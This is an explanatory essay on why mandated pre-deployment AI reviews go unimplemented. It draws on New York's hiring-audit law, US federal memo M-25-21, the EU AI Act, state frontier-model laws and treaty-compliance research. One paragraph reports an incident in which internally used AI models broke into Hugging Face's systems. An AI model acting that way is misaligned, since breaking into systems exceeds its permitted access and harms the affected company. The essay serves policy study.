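# Why mandated pre-deployment AI reviews may go unimplemented, and what closes the gap

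## What review mandates require and how to tell whether they are carried out

A pre-deployment review is any test, audit or impact assessment that a rule requires before an AI system goes into use. Regulators have long asked for similar checks in other fields, such as trials before a drug reaches patients and an environmental assessment before a dam is built. Since about 2021, legislators and officials have extended the idea to AI through a city law on hiring software, instructions to US federal agencies, the European Union's AI Act, several US state laws on the largest models and one treaty that is not yet in force. These duties may go unmet, and they are hardest to carry out for governments and firms with little money, few staff or no in-house expertise.

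No binding global treaty on pre-deployment review has a compliance record, so any forecast of how one would fare must rely partly on domestic AI mandates, which are few and recent, and partly on analogies with older treaties on other subjects.

### The mandates

New York City passed an early review mandate, Local Law 144, in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have had an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the previous year, must post a summary of the results and must tell candidates about the tool. The auditor mainly calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer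 that publishes a ratio of 0.4 and keeps using the tool has complied, though it may be liable under ordinary discrimination law. Few employers have published an audit.

On 3 April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deploying it and to complete a written impact assessment. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memo presumes this for many uses, including patient diagnosis, eligibility for benefits and the identification of criminal suspects. An agency that cannot inspect a vendor's model must test it another way, such as by querying it and observing the outputs. Someone in the agency who took no part in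 development must review the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document all this. A high-impact use that does not meet the requirements must stop. The memo also allows several exceptions. An official can determine in writing that a listed use is not high-impact. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would raise risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. Small, short pilots are exempt if the same officer certifies them. The review rules do not cover national security systems or the intelligence agencies.

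The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains two easily confused regimes. One governs high-risk *systems*, meaning AI used for purposes such as recruitment, education, border control or access to essential services, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. The provider must complete a conformity assessment before sale. Providers of most stand-alone systems do this themselves, but some biometric systems and many products need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. These requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

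The other regime governs general-purpose *models*, whatever people later use them for, and has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must evaluate any model that carries "systemic risk", including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models. High-risk systems fall mainly to the member states, each of which must name at least one authority to oversee the notified bodies and at least one to police the market. Zenner (2024), in *The AI Act*, counted 88 separate national-level responsibilities in the law, 55 of them enforcement activities. A government can therefore fail to carry out its own duties under the Act before any firm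 does.

Three US states have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025), has applied since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a yearly framework on how they identify and limit catastrophic risks, including risks from a model's use inside the company (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also publish a transparency report "before or concurrently with" deployment (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). For large developers, the report summarises risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators (Steptoe, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations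 Under the First AI Safety Act*). The statute requires no outside evaluation and sets no pass mark. It requires review indirectly, because a large developer must follow its own published framework, including any assessments it promises there.

New York State's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and goes further. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A yearly audit is not quite a pre-deployment review, since a developer may release several models between audits.

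The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, calls for parties to require testing before a system's first use, but only "where appropriate". Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May, and no date of entry into force (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states (encyclopedia entry, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU is not a member state, so all three were still missing.

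The signatories in that register range from Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino, which have small administrations, to the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, so their capacity to implement the treaty differs. Each party also chooses how far to apply the treaty to private companies. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply its principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". Two parties could therefore both comply even if only one reviews commercial AI.

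Outside the EU and the United States, binding duties are scarce. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, coded the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Apart from the EU, none of the twenty imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, and almost every evaluation body in the sample lacks the power to act on its findings. This may change. Kenya and Nigeria, which have modest budgets, are drafting some of the most demanding duties on providers in the sample.

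Treaty proposals go well beyond current law. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that many would make further development or deployment depend on evaluation results. The threshold for covering a model ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 training operations across the proposals. Scholefield and colleagues favour mandatory audits of models, security and governance under an international network of AI safety institutes that could pause development.

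The most prominent recent plan is a proposal for US legislation by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which he published on 30 November, names five principles, starting with risk assessment and with testing and auditing. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, companies would assess risk each time they begin training a frontier model or deploy one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. The plan is an outline, not a bill, and Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passes.

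### Implementation, compliance and effectiveness

When people say a rule "works", they may mean one of three things. Implementation is the steps a party takes to carry out a duty, such as appointing an authority, hiring assessors and doing the review. Compliance is conduct that matches the rule. Effectiveness is whether the rule reduces the problem that prompted it.

Implementation, compliance and effectiveness do not always occur together. A federal agency could name a chief AI officer, write templates and train its reviewers, then launch a benefits system two weeks before the impact assessment is finished. It would have implemented much of M-25-21 without complying with it. An employer in New York that has never bought screening software complies with Local Law 144 without having implemented anything. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.4 and keeps using its software has both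 implemented the law and complied with it, but its candidates are no better off unless the publicity helps them.

Even a prompt and honest review can miss the danger. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science. Changing the wording of a test prompt can shift a model's score significantly, and no tester can foresee every way a model might cause harm. They cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Most of what researchers can count is appointed authorities and published documents, and because reviews can miss dangers, these counts measure implementation or compliance but are not evidence that AI does less harm.

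### Six steps from duty to decision

Between a legal duty and a changed decision about an AI system, six things have to happen.

1. The party accepts that the rule covers the system. A federal official who decides that a listed use is not high-impact ends the matter here.
2. A competent assessor is available, with enough skill, time and access to the system to reach a judgement.
3. The assessor finishes the review before deployment.
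4. The party reports the result to whomever the rule names, be it a regulator or the public.
5. Someone checks the report, which means more than receiving it.
6. A bad result can change or delay deployment, because an authority has the power to intervene or because the party has bound itself to act.

The third step raises the question of what "deployment" means. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that a model used only for internal research had the broadest confirmed role. A review due at public release would come too late for such a model, or would never happen. Andrš argues that the EU Act may cover such models anyway, and Amodei's plan would resolve the question by starting the review timeline at training or first internal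 use.

Each step has a success rate. Let p₁ be the share of systems within the rule's scope whose owners accept that it applies, p₂ the share *of those* for which a competent assessor is available, and so on, each rate counting only the systems that got through all the earlier steps. The share that gets through everything is then

R = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

R measures externally assured implementation, meaning how often outsiders have good grounds to believe that a review took place and could have made a difference. If each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time, the share of systems for which every step so far has succeeded falls from 80% to 64%, 51%, 41%, 33% and finally about 26%. For R to reach 80%, every step would have to succeed more than 96% of the time.

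It also matters which steps fail. Suppose five steps each succeed 95% of the time and the sixth, such as the supply of assessors, succeeds 20% of the time. R is then about 15%. Perfecting the five good steps would raise R only to 20%, while doubling the weak step's success rate would raise it to 31%. A government with little money therefore has a reason to find its worst step before spending on any of the others. If any step's rate is zero, R is also zero, so better reporting does nothing for external assurance where nobody checks the reports.

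The formula is exact only because the rates are conditional, so separate surveys of each step would not be enough to calculate R. If six surveys each found 80%, R could be anywhere from zero, with different systems failing at each step, to 80%, with the same systems succeeding at every step. The 26% figure assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated. They probably cluster, since a ministry that cannot hire assessors is unlikely to have people who can check reports. An average across countries could then look tolerable while the poorest administrations had rates close to zero. Finding out would require following the same systems from start to finish, and there appears to be no study that does this for any AI mandate. The first rate is the hardest to measure because its denominator includes systems that nobody has declared.

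R also deliberately excludes reviews that a firm acts on but never reports. If a firm's engineers test a model, dislike what they find and delay the release by a month without telling a regulator, the review has affected the decision, but it fails at the fourth step and doesn't count toward R. R is therefore a lower bound on the share of systems for which a review could have changed the decision, and the true share may be much higher. Firms do sometimes slow down without a legal requirement. Stanton reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. The public knows about that delay because Amodei chose to write about it.

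## Why parties break rules: the managerial and enforcement explanations

A review can fail to happen at any of the six steps, and the remedy depends on the reason. A ministry with no assessors needs to get some, but a developer that has plenty and skips the review to launch a month earlier needs a reason to wait. Treaty scholars have debated since the early 1990s which case is typical. On the managerial model, most non-compliance comes from unclear rules, lack of capacity and lack of time, and the best response is help and transparency. On the enforcement model, parties break demanding rules because they benefit from doing so, and they will comply only if they lose more than they gain from a violation.

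### The managerial model

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally tend to keep treaties. They concede that nobody can measure how well states do so in general. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan, and there is no obvious way to score that record. The rival claim, that states keep treaties only when it suits them, is just as hard to test. Chayes and Chayes therefore treat both claims as working assumptions, and they adopt the first because they think it is more useful to people who want to raise compliance.

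They do give three reasons to think it plausible. First, analysing decisions takes time that governments lack, so officials usually follow an existing rule without recalculating whether it still serves the state's interests, and anyone in a ministry who proposes an open violation has a lot of persuading to do. Second, international law binds a state only if the state agrees, and years of negotiation fit the text to what the parties want, or change what they want. If violations of a treaty are widespread, Chayes and Chayes suspect that its terms didn't match the parties' interests before they suspect disobedience. Third, officials feel obliged to keep treaties, and other states react more strongly to a breach than to the same act where no treaty forbids it.

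These reasons apply unevenly to AI reviews. Firms don't consent to domestic law. No employer in New York negotiated Local Law 144, for example. Consent may also mean less for a small state. Chayes and Chayes note that developing countries, with few resources for coordinating their ministries, may rely on the judgement of whoever they sent to the talks. The ministry that must later find assessors may never have weighed the cost. Habit helps only where a procedure already exists. A drug regulator has one for assessing another drug, but most bodies asked to assess an AI system would have to invent one.

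If states mostly mean to comply, something else must explain their failures. Chayes and Chayes name three causes.

**Ambiguity.** The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required early-warning radars to be on the edge of each country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, and it was debatable whether that counted as the edge. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet Union to build its next radar, at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. More detailed drafting only partly solves the problem, since each precise rule creates loopholes around it.

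A party can also follow a careful internal process and still leave its compliance ambiguous. When the Reagan administration tested parts of a space-based missile defence, a legal unit in the Defense Department checked each test against an intricate set of rules and concluded that the programme complied with the treaty. The rules were secret, and outsiders often could not see the design limits that made a test lawful. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. A regulator faces much the same problem when a developer clears its own model against unpublished criteria.

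**Limited capacity.** Any state, however poor, can refrain from exploding nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur emissions by 30% it has to pass rules, hire inspectors and make power stations and drivers obey. Pre-deployment review is a duty of the second kind. Chayes and Chayes' best evidence comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after signature, only about half the member states had fully reported their yearly consumption, as the treaty required. A group of experts concluded that most of the others were developing countries that could not report without technical help. Enforcement has gaps in rich states too. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany despite export controls in both.

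**Time.** Large social and economic changes take years, so compliance measured soon after a treaty begins can look worse than it will become. Negotiators often plan for this by starting with weak duties. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer required little beyond cooperation in research. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut in the main chemicals by 2000, and by 1990 the parties had agreed to phase them out completely by the same date. The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI rules to December 2027 also gives parties time, but no weaker duties to practise on in the meantime.

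Each cause has its own remedy. Better dispute settlement addresses ambiguity, technical and financial help addresses weak capacity, and transparency brings national policy into line over time. In practice, these remedies merge into what Chayes and Chayes call "jawboning". Other parties ask the suspected violator to explain itself, examine each excuse, and offer help where that would remove the excuse. A state with no excuses left must either comply or defy the rule openly, which even powerful states find uncomfortable. The Soviet Union, for example, at first said that its Krasnoyarsk radar tracked objects in space, but after years of argument it admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar.

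It is unclear how much of that was persuasion, because the United States had tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar, which gave the Soviet Union something to lose. Threats also played a part in other successes in the article. Japan joined a moratorium on whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions, and it accepted a ban on ivory imports under a mixture of economic and reputational threats. Chayes and Chayes report these pressures openly. They reserve coercion for egregious cases and do not claim that it never works.

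Enforcers do not aim for perfect compliance. American police tolerate average speeds perhaps ten miles per hour above the limit, and Chayes and Chayes think a treaty needs only enough compliance to protect its purpose. A regulator of hiring software might likewise accept some missing reviews while the compliance rate improves. The argument is much weaker for the few most capable models, where a single missing review could matter more than a thousand missing reviews of other systems.

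### The enforcement reply

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high and enforcement rare, but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. Their analogy is a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district without cuts. She counts about the same small number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that an orchestra may choose easier music when it rehearses less.

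Few governments spend years negotiating a rule they expect everyone to break, so the treaties available for study are mostly ones that parties could keep without much enforcement. Because of this selection problem, high compliance with existing treaties is weak evidence of how well states would comply with the more demanding ones they avoided.

A fair comparison of treaties has to account for how hard each one is to comply with. Downs and colleagues measure this by depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes a state depart from what it would have done without one. A treaty requiring a 30% cut in emissions is shallow if emissions were going to fall by 28% anyway. They argue that the Montreal Protocol was shallow by this standard, since most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification. A country can find a chemical easy to give up and still lack the staff to track its use, so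 this argument is consistent with the evidence on reporting.

Their model of tariffs shows why depth should call for enforcement. Two states each charge a 100% tariff and consider equal cuts. Both gain if both cut, but each would gain more by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. If one cheats, the other responds by abandoning the treaty for some number of periods. Let *G* be the one-off gain from cheating, *B* the benefit per period from a treaty that both sides keep, *T* the number of punishment periods and δ the discount factor, meaning the value today of one unit of benefit next period. Cheating does not pay if

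G ≤ B × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5%. The sum in brackets then gives the cost of punishment to the cheater, in multiples of *B*. A lower discount factor, such as 0.8, makes the same punishments much weaker:

| Length of punishment | Cost to the cheater, δ = 0.95 | Cost to the cheater, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.95 × B | 0.80 × B |
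| 2 periods | 1.85 × B | 1.44 × B |
| 10 periods | 7.6 × B | 3.6 × B |
| Endless | 19 × B | 4 × B |

In their example, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs two periods of punishment to deter cheating, which implies that the gain from cheating is between 0.95 and 1.85 times the treaty's benefit per period. Deeper cuts raise both, but the gain rises faster. With the quadratic utilities in their appendix, doubling the cut quadruples the gain. At a cut of 37.19%, the gain is nineteen times the benefit, so only endless punishment can deter cheating. No treaty with deeper cuts can be enforced, even though both states would be better off under one.

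The figure of 37.19% depends on the utilities that Downs and colleagues assumed, so it is not a forecast for real tariffs or AI. The general relationship still carries over to AI: a rule that delays a valuable product needs a larger penalty than one that only requires a form, and the penalty must be larger still for a party that cares little about the future. A developer that expects rivals to overtake it within months could be such a party. Downs and colleagues add that a penalty must at least match what the violator gained, regardless of the harm to others. A fine based only on the harm from one missing audit could be far smaller than the revenue from launching early.

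They support the model with cases that ambiguity and incapacity explain poorly. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons where the limit was 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, which confusion about the treaty's wording does not explain. Under eleven international fisheries commissions, rich states were often the main violators. They could have afforded to monitor their catches, but saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen while others overfished. When governments deepened their trade commitments in the 1990s, they also strengthened enforcement by making it much harder for a losing party to block a ruling or the retaliation that followed it.

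Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954, an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. In 1978, governments began to require separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the discharged water, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes stress that an inspector can see a tank, whereas nobody could watch a captain at sea. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost of about $20,000 a day. Easier inspection and the threat of detention arrived together, so the case cannot show which one improved compliance. It suggests that an AI rule might copy both by requiring something outsiders can check and making market access depend on it.

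The enforcement argument's own evidence includes a weak point, because several arms treaties of the late Cold War made deep cuts with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the collapse of Soviet power had changed what the Soviet side would have done anyway, so the cuts were shallower than they look. That may be right, but measuring a treaty's depth always requires a guess about what the parties would have done without it, and a flexible enough guess can explain away almost any counterexample. Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined.

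They also argue that penalties tend to be weak because political leaders expect that they will sometimes want to break the rule themselves, to satisfy a powerful domestic industry. Leaders therefore set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still cheat when the pressure is great. If the same is true of AI, we should expect governments that host valuable developers to write generous waivers and modest sanctions into any treaty they sign.

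### Later tests

The Gothenburg Protocol, a 1999 agreement on air pollution among mainly European states, is an unusually clean test of the three managerial causes. It set each party numerical emission ceilings for four pollutants, to be met by 2010, so researchers can compare reported emissions with the targets instead of asking experts who complied. The wording was clear, and the parties never disagreed about what it required. They had adequate time, and unexpected developments explained only a small part of the shortfalls. Statistical analysis across the parties showed no positive effect of political capacity on compliance.

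Regressions on a larger set of 176 national targets under five air pollution protocols show the same pattern. They control for how ambitious each target was, which earlier work mostly did not. In the simplest model, a one-unit increase on the World Bank's index of government effectiveness, roughly the difference between Portugal and Finland, went with emissions about 11 percentage points worse relative to the target. Higher capacity went with worse compliance in all twelve main models, and the result was statistically significant in eleven.

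Norway may show how that can happen. *Norms, Incentives, or Deadlines?* (Kokkvoll Tveit, 2018) examines why a former leader in controlling air pollution far exceeded its 2010 ceiling for nitrogen oxides. Norwegian experts had warned the government repeatedly, and a 1999 estimate put the cost of compliance at only 200–300 million kroner a year. Yet ministers rejected a tax on these emissions several times, while other capable officials helped the oil and gas industry to expand. A skilled civil service serves whichever goals its government puts first. Norway finally imposed the tax in 2007, too late to meet the deadline. The tax also fits the enforcement model badly, because a government interested only in its own net benefit would not have adopted such costly measures.

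These results are a serious problem for the managerial model in Europe, but they are weak evidence about the poorest administrations. Even the weaker parties had ministries that could measure emissions and collect taxes, so comparing Portugal with Finland can't show what happens in a state with no qualified assessor. Wealthier countries also tend to have more polluting industries, which may explain part of the negative result. There is more evidence on compliance with EU law, but it is mixed. Some studies find better compliance where bureaucracies are more effective, and others find that capacity has little or no effect.

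*Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010) reviewed research on war, trade, the environment and human rights, and the evidence it covers does not consistently favour one model. An expert-coded database of about thirty environmental regimes showed that compliance tended to rise over time even as many obligations deepened. The project's directors took this as evidence against Downs and colleagues, but it would count strongly against them only if enforcement had stayed the same while the obligations deepened. The database was also a problem for the managerial explanation, because regimes that set easier duties for some parties had lower compliance. But negotiators may grant easier duties where they expect poor compliance, so the easier duties need not have caused it.

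Evidence from trade gives the enforcement model better support. According to Simmons, Chad Bown found that power imbalances between trading partners help explain which governments break the rules outright and which use the legal exceptions. A study by Judith Kelley supports the idea that some states feel bound by their promises. Between 2002 and 2006, the United States pressed other countries to promise never to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, and threatened to withdraw military aid from those that refused. States that had already joined the court and had a strong commitment to the rule of law were more likely to refuse. Costa Rica, Estonia and Australia refused, citing their earlier obligations, but Botswana gave in.

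Kelley's result is valuable because the pressure came from outside. Simmons warns that in most of the other work, states had chosen which treaties to join and what the treaties would say, so researchers struggle to separate a treaty's effect from the motives that led to it. This selection problem has no perfect statistical solution, and an AI treaty would have it too. If the first twenty parties to a review treaty were the twenty governments most eager to review AI, their good record would not reliably predict how the next fifty would behave. Jonas Tallberg's study of the European Union, which combines help with sanctions, suggests that in practice there may be no need to choose between the managerial and enforcement models.

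### From states to firms

Firms will deploy most AI systems, but treaty research has paid less attention to firms than to states. Simmons urges scholars to collect data on companies' policies and actions. One result in the review gives some reason to apply treaty research to national regulation. Michael Zürn and Christian Joerges compared similar rules at the national, regional and international levels and did not find compliance systematically better within nation states. Even a regulator backed by courts has to consider whether firms are able and willing to comply, as a treaty secretariat does with states.

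The study of why firms comply grew partly out of research on crime (Simpson and Van Rooij, 2026, *The Criminology of Regulation*). In an influential early essay, Robert Kagan and John Scholz (1984) distinguished three pictures of the firm that breaks a rule. The *amoral calculator* breaks it when the expected profit exceeds the expected penalty. The *political citizen* is generally willing to obey the law but dissents from a rule it thinks unreasonable. The *incompetent* firm means to comply but fails because managers don't know the rule or can't make their staff follow it. A regulator needs to police calculators, use its authority to persuade dissenters or change a bad rule, and advise incompetent firms.

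The enforcement model describes calculators and the managerial model describes incompetent firms, but dissenters don't clearly fit either. An employer might refuse a bias audit because it believes that ratios of selection rates measure the wrong thing, and neither training nor a small fine would address that objection. A regulator that sees only a missing review cannot tell which kind of firm it is dealing with, and a calculating firm has an incentive to plead incompetence. One company can also be both calculating and incompetent, for instance if a product team skips a review to save time and the legal department never notices.

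Kagan and Scholz's exploratory work drew on in-depth interviews with officials and businesses, not a systematic sample, so it cannot show how common each type is. Later evidence from US workplace inspections suggests that calculation only partly explains whether firms comply. Safety improved in plants after inspectors imposed penalties, but the size of the penalty made little difference. A fine may work partly by bringing a neglected problem to a manager's attention, in which case even small AI penalties could help with inattentive firms. They would do less to deter a developer that has already compared the fine with the value of launching early.

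### When a party will carry out a review

The two models can be joined in one condition with two parts. A party carries out a review if it is able to, and if

C + D ≤ V + qF + M

Here *C* is the cost of the review and *D* is the cost of the delay it causes. On the other side, *V* is the party's own benefit from the review, such as finding a fault before customers do. *V* can include the value a party places on keeping its word, which Kelley's evidence suggests is not zero. Also on that side, a penalty for skipping the review has probability *q* and size *F*, and *M* is the expected loss from being shut out of a market.

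Suppose a firm can hire an assessor for $200,000, but waiting for one delays the launch by six weeks at $100,000 a week. The review costs $800,000 in all. The firm expects $250,000 of benefit from the review, and skipping it carries a 5% chance of a $1 million penalty but no loss of market access. The right-hand side is therefore $300,000, so the firm skips the review. It would do the same if the government paid the assessor's bill, because the delay alone costs $600,000. If the government instead trained enough assessors to cut the wait to one week, the cost would fall to $300,000 and the firm would be just willing to do the review. Raising the chance of a penalty to 55% would also be just enough, even with the six-week wait. Penalties in actual AI laws range from hundreds of dollars to a percentage of worldwide turnover, so *F* can be trivial or decisive.

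The firm in this example could have complied and chose not to, but its choice stemmed from a shortage of assessors, so the best remedy might be the managerial one. Unwillingness can also look like inability. A government that says it has no reviewers may have engineers it prefers to use elsewhere, just as the rich fishing states could have monitored their catches. Ability is nearly fixed over a few months, and no penalty will produce an assessor in a country that has none, but over several years it depends heavily on what the government is willing to pay for.

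The condition leaves out habit and the risk of an unwelcome result. Chayes and Chayes would object that officials mostly follow rules by habit, without calculating whether to comply. This is probably true when a review costs little, but the calculation becomes more likely as the cost of delay grows and the decision reaches senior people. An employer that publishes a poor impact ratio also gives evidence to anyone suing it for discrimination, which lowers *V*, perhaps below zero. A rule with no pass mark may therefore be less shallow than it looks.

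The managerial model predicts that missing AI reviews will cluster where staff are few, the rule is new or its scope is unclear. In such places, cheap and harmless systems should go unreviewed about as often as valuable ones. Guidance, money and time should raise the review rate even if penalties stay the same, and well-staffed developers should mostly comply. The enforcement model predicts that missing reviews will cluster where delay is expensive or a bad result is likely, even at the richest firms. Compliance should be high where a law requires only what developers already do, and should fall as the law requires more, unless penalties or the chance of detection also rise. High early compliance with a law such as California's SB 53, which lets large developers write their own frameworks, would therefore fit both models.

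A comparison within one organisation would help more. A US federal agency under memo M-25-21 has the same legal office and largely the same reviewers for all its high-impact uses. If it completes assessments for minor systems but misses them for those it most needs to keep running, a general lack of capacity is a poor explanation. If the gaps fall evenly across its uses and close once it hires reviewers, the managerial model fits better. But important systems may be harder to assess, so the first pattern alone would not be conclusive. A regulator could separate the two explanations by offering a random half of firms a qualified assessor, free and without a wait, while leaving penalties unchanged. A higher review rate in that half would point to capacity. If the offer made no difference and the rate rose only when the regulator later increased inspections, the firms were already able to comply.

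## How unclear scope lets systems escape review

In New York City and in the US government, the organization that would have to do a review usually decides whether the rule covers its system. It knows best how it uses the system, but it also saves the most time and money by deciding that the rule does not apply.

### Local Law 144 and the missing audits

New York City's hiring law covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about candidates. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase in its final rules of April 2023. The law applies if an employer relies only on the tool's score or ranking, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as by a human recruiter.

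This test depends on how the employer uses the software as well as on the software itself. Suppose two banks lease the same tool for ranking résumés. One gives the ranking 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and a written test. The other weights all three equally. Only the first bank needs an audit. A candidate who applies to both can't see the weights, and a bank that never wrote them down may not be sure of them either.

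*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined how much outsiders could learn about compliance with the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 of the candidate notices that the law requires, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

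The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The researchers also added employers whose audits they had found in a pilot study, which probably raised the 5% figure.

But 5% is not a compliance rate, because nobody outside these companies knows how many of them the law covered. If it covered all 267, then 5% of covered employers had posted an audit. If it covered a tenth of them, including all 14 that posted, the rate was about half. Some of the 14 may even have published an audit that they didn't owe, out of caution or to look responsible. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, a state of public knowledge in which a missing review cannot be called a violation, because outsiders cannot tell whether the duty applied. They list seven explanations for an employer's missing documents, which differ greatly in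 what they imply:

| Explanation | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool meets the test |
| It has decided that its tool falls outside the law | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
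| It has an audit and is withholding the results | Yes |
| It sends notices to candidates by email or post (this explains a missing notice, not a missing audit) | No |
| It has posted the documents where few people would find them | Possibly, since the law requires a conspicuous place |

The researchers emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. Only 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. Two sent audits that the students had not found. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. That is a lawful way to avoid an audit, and some supporters of the law may have wanted this result. Employers' websites also showed how confusing the test for coverage was. One employer published an audit under a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Others said that they did not rely *solely* on automated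 tools, which does not by itself exempt them from the law.

Some evidence also points to deliberate concealment. Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally treat a selection ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study by Lara Groves and colleagues said that many, if not most, tools on the market fail the rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed its audit, which showed two ratios below 0.8, before the students began to search.

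An employer might well decide that hiding a bad result is cheaper than disclosing it. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. These employers had found an auditor and finished the review, so a lack of capacity does not explain why they withheld the results.

Later evidence makes it less likely that employers publish only flattering results. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure of nine in 386 because the reports in the Cornell study averaged about 30 ratios each, so a small share of low ratios can leave a large share of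 audits with at least one. Still, neither study shows what the unpublished audits contain.

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. This gap is weak evidence of noncompliance, because much of the software may do nothing that the law covers and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

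Renewals are better evidence, because an employer that has published one audit has usually accepted that the law applies. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some of the employers and vendors behind the other 12 may have dropped the tool, and an audit from December 2023 was not yet due for renewal when the search ended. But these explanations would have to cover nearly half the reports, so some employers probably did not renew audits that the law still required.

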